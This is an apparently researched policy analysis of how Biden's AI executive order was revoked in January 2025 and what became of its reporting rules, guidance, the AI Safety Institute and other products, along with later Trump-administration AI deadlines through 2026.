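In the November 2023 article that launched the tracker, Stanford HAI warned that "a presidential transition could lead to revocation" of executive orders. According to The Washington Times (2024), Donald Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Republican Party put the promise into its July 2024 platform, which Fortune (2024) quoted: "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation".

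Forecasters expected a repeal too. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, asked whether anyone would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028. It opened on 19 January 2024, and the 31 forecasters put the chance at 89%. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the question allowed almost five years and counted amendments, and some forecasters may have changed their predictions after the election.

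Predictions of a quick repeal came mostly after Trump had won. Improve the News' *Will Trump rescind Biden's AI safety order* collects several. Samuel Hammond predicted a likely "day one repeal" on 8 November 2024, and Oliver Roberts predicted in December that the repeal would come in January. On 9 November, the betting exchange Kalshi opened a market, *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024), with a cut-off of 1 May 2025. It attracted $38,220 of trading and paid out on "yes".

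Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14148, lists Biden's AI order 59th among the actions it revokes. The stated reasons are general complaints about the previous administration's "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", such as its diversity programmes and border policy, and none of them is about AI.

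Three days later, the administration explained its reasons on AI, saying Biden's order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and threatened American technological leadership, according to Fortune (2025). The complaint about burdens fits only a small part of the order, whose main direct duty on companies was the reporting rule for the largest models and computing clusters. It is stronger for indirect burdens, since agencies could have built further rules on the guidance they were writing.

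Most of the order's deadlines had passed by the time Trump took office. By Stanford's count, at most six or seven remained, including those for the National Science Foundation's four new research institutes and the budget office's instructions on labelling AI-made content. The revocation also ended the 42 requirements without a deadline, many of which called for continuing work.

Stanford HAI then added a notice to the top of the tracker saying that it would "no longer be updated" because Trump had rescinded the order. In practice, Stanford HAI had stopped its checks seven months earlier.

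### What revocation changes in law

Once a president revokes an executive order, agencies no longer have to finish the tasks in it and can't rely on it as authority for new ones. Anything they have already issued stays in place until someone withdraws it. To undo a final regulation, an agency normally has to propose the change, take public comments and publish a new rule. It can withdraw guidance or an internal memo much more easily. A proposed rule binds nobody, so an agency that dislikes one can leave it unfinished. Revoking the order doesn't affect duties that Congress has written into statute.

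None of the products discussed below was a final regulation, so the new administration could drop or rewrite all of them fairly quickly, but it had to decide what to do with each. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley similarly wrote in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that attention would now turn to how the administration handled particular projects.

### The review under Executive Order 14179

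Trump set up a process for those decisions on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 5 of that order works as follows:

1. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser review everything agencies did under Biden's order.
2. They identify any action that is or may be inconsistent with the new policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", or that may be an obstacle to it.
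3. Agency heads suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allows.
4. Where this takes time, agencies grant every exemption available in the meantime.

A separate paragraph gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memos, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on how they buy it.

The sections of the order that give instructions start a review but do not themselves revoke anything. The order's opening is therefore misleading when it says that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". Tech Policy Press' *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in a policy tracker, repeats the claim.

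The three advisers had to begin "immediately", but the order set no date for finishing and did not require them to publish their findings, so the requirement would have been hard to verify by the tracker's standards. Most of what is publicly known comes from agencies' separate decisions. Eric Gastfriend, who directed the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies within days of the repeal. His account is plausible, but he was speaking from outside the agencies.

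In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) asked the public to name federal laws, rules and guidance that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The request covered the whole federal government, so it was not a report on the review, but it suggests that the administration was still looking for obstacles at that point.

### What became of the main products

The table lists the AI Safety Institute separately from NIST's guidance, and the Labor Department's guidance separately from the housing department's, because different things happened to them. Each entry gives the status on the date shown, and some products may have changed again since.

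| Outcome | Product | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never finished | Reporting by AI developers | Commerce proposed a permanent rule | 11 September 2024 |
| Never finished | Cloud-provider reporting | Commerce proposed a rule | 29 January 2024 |
| Replaced | Budget office memo M-24-10 | The office issued M-25-21 instead | 3 April 2025 |
| Replaced | Patent guidance | The patent office rescinded it and issued a new version | 28 November 2025 |
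| Replacement ordered | DNA-synthesis screening framework | Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it | 5 May 2025 |
| Continued | NIST's generative AI guidance | NIST published the final version | 26 July 2024 |
| Continued under a new name | AI Safety Institute | Commerce renamed it | 3 June 2025 |
| Continued | Research computing pilot | The AI action plan backed a lasting version | 23 July 2025 |
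| Lost its main basis | Labor's guidance for contractors | Trump revoked the 1965 order behind it | 21 January 2025 |
| Withdrawn | Housing guidance | The housing department withdrew it | September 2025 |

Commerce had begun surveying AI developers in January 2024, work the tracker marked as in progress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have made this data collection permanent, requiring companies to tell the government every quarter if they were training models or acquiring computing clusters above set thresholds. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalised in its entry of the same title (2024).

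AGORA collected its copy of that document in November 2024, so the entry is weak evidence about later years, but other evidence is consistent with it. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) gave a 15% chance that reporting requirements would still be in place at the end of that year. When Trump signed a new AI order in June 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that it put no formal obligations on developers. The new order also dropped the administration's idea from six months earlier of exploring whether the country needed a national reporting standard.

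The cloud-provider proposal had a second legal basis, an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. As the Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it published the proposal, that order had already directed Commerce to propose that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's order added the duty to report when those customers trained powerful AI models. The draft text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required companies to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and to keep the records for two years after an account closed.

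Revoking Biden's order therefore removed the basis for only part of the proposal. Commerce could have finished the identity checks under Trump's instruction, but AGORA lists the whole rule as proposed but not finalised. The tracker's "implemented" label for this line was still correct, because Biden had asked Commerce only to propose a rule.

Commerce returned to a related problem in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power abroad. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know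 it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November. It is an export control rather than a late version of the cloud proposal, because it depends on where customers have their headquarters and how much computing power they use, while the earlier proposal concerned what they were training.

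The budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025, ten days after the 60-day deadline in Executive Order 14179. The new memo puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly but keeps much of the old structure. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, and they must still apply minimum safeguards to their riskiest uses of AI or stop those uses.

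Agencies also still have to publish inventories. In August 2024, the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) based this duty on an act of Congress, Biden's order and the memo M-24-10. The office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the same act, Trump's 2020 order and the memo M-25-21. The annual inventory would probably have survived without either memo, because Congress had put it into statute in 2022.

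Under the patent office's February 2024 guidance, a person who used AI could count as an inventor only by contributing significantly to the invention, a test borrowed from cases about joint inventors. The office rescinded that guidance on 28 November 2025 in its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. The new version treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention. Both versions allow only humans to be inventors.

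The DNA-synthesis framework was replaced in a less orderly way. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He kept the screening requirement for federally funded researchers and asked for stronger enforcement, but the deadline of 3 August passed without a new framework. At least for that period, the policy was weaker in practice than before, because funding agencies had barely begun to apply the old framework and were waiting for its replacement.

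NIST had finished its main generative AI guidance, a companion to its AI risk framework, on the order's deadline of 26 July 2024. The guidance was voluntary, so revoking the order did not change its legal force. Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST that would help carry the order out but was not part of it. Commerce kept the institute after Trump revoked the order, and on 3 June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. In May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, listed the centre's voluntary testing agreements with five leading AI companies as operational. The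 summary of *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025), an article on the legal site Lawfare, therefore overstated the revocation's effect when it described it as reversing the creation of "infrastructure for testing frontier AI models".

The new administration also supported the research computing pilot. Its 2025 action plan called for a "lean and sustainable" operation to connect more researchers to computing power and data, and the National Science Foundation then invited proposals for a centre to run it.

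Changes in civil rights policy did more to undo the Labor and housing guidance than the repeal of the AI order did. Labor's guidance explained how federal contractors' equal-opportunity duties applied to AI hiring tools. Most of those duties came from a 1965 executive order, which Trump revoked on 21 January 2025 in Executive Order 14173, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity*. Contractors kept their separate statutory duties towards disabled people and veterans. In September 2025, the housing department withdrew its two documents on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening and online advertising, along with older fair-housing guidance unrelated to AI. The Act still applies to landlords who use algorithms.

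### The deadlines that followed

The Trump administration has set many AI tasks of its own. Its July 2025 plan contains over 90 federal policy actions, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. Most have no deadline, but orders signed the same day set some. Commerce, for example, had 90 days to set up a programme for exporting American AI, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. A December 2025 order told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to State of AI's *Federal vs State AI Regulation*. The June 2026 order gave agencies 30 to 60 days for a series of cybersecurity tasks, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. It also asked developers to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. An earlier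 draft had reportedly asked for up to 90 days, but Trump pulled it on 21 May, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies also sets dates in December 2026 and January 2027.

It is unclear whether anyone independent publishes a line-by-line check of these tasks. Tech Policy Press gives Executive Order 14179 a single entry with the status "Published", which shows that the order exists but not whether agencies carried out its individual instructions. Parts of the newer work would also be harder to check than most of Biden's order, because several of the June 2026 tasks concern national security systems and the accord's commitments belong to private companies. Outsiders will depend heavily on what agencies and companies choose to release.
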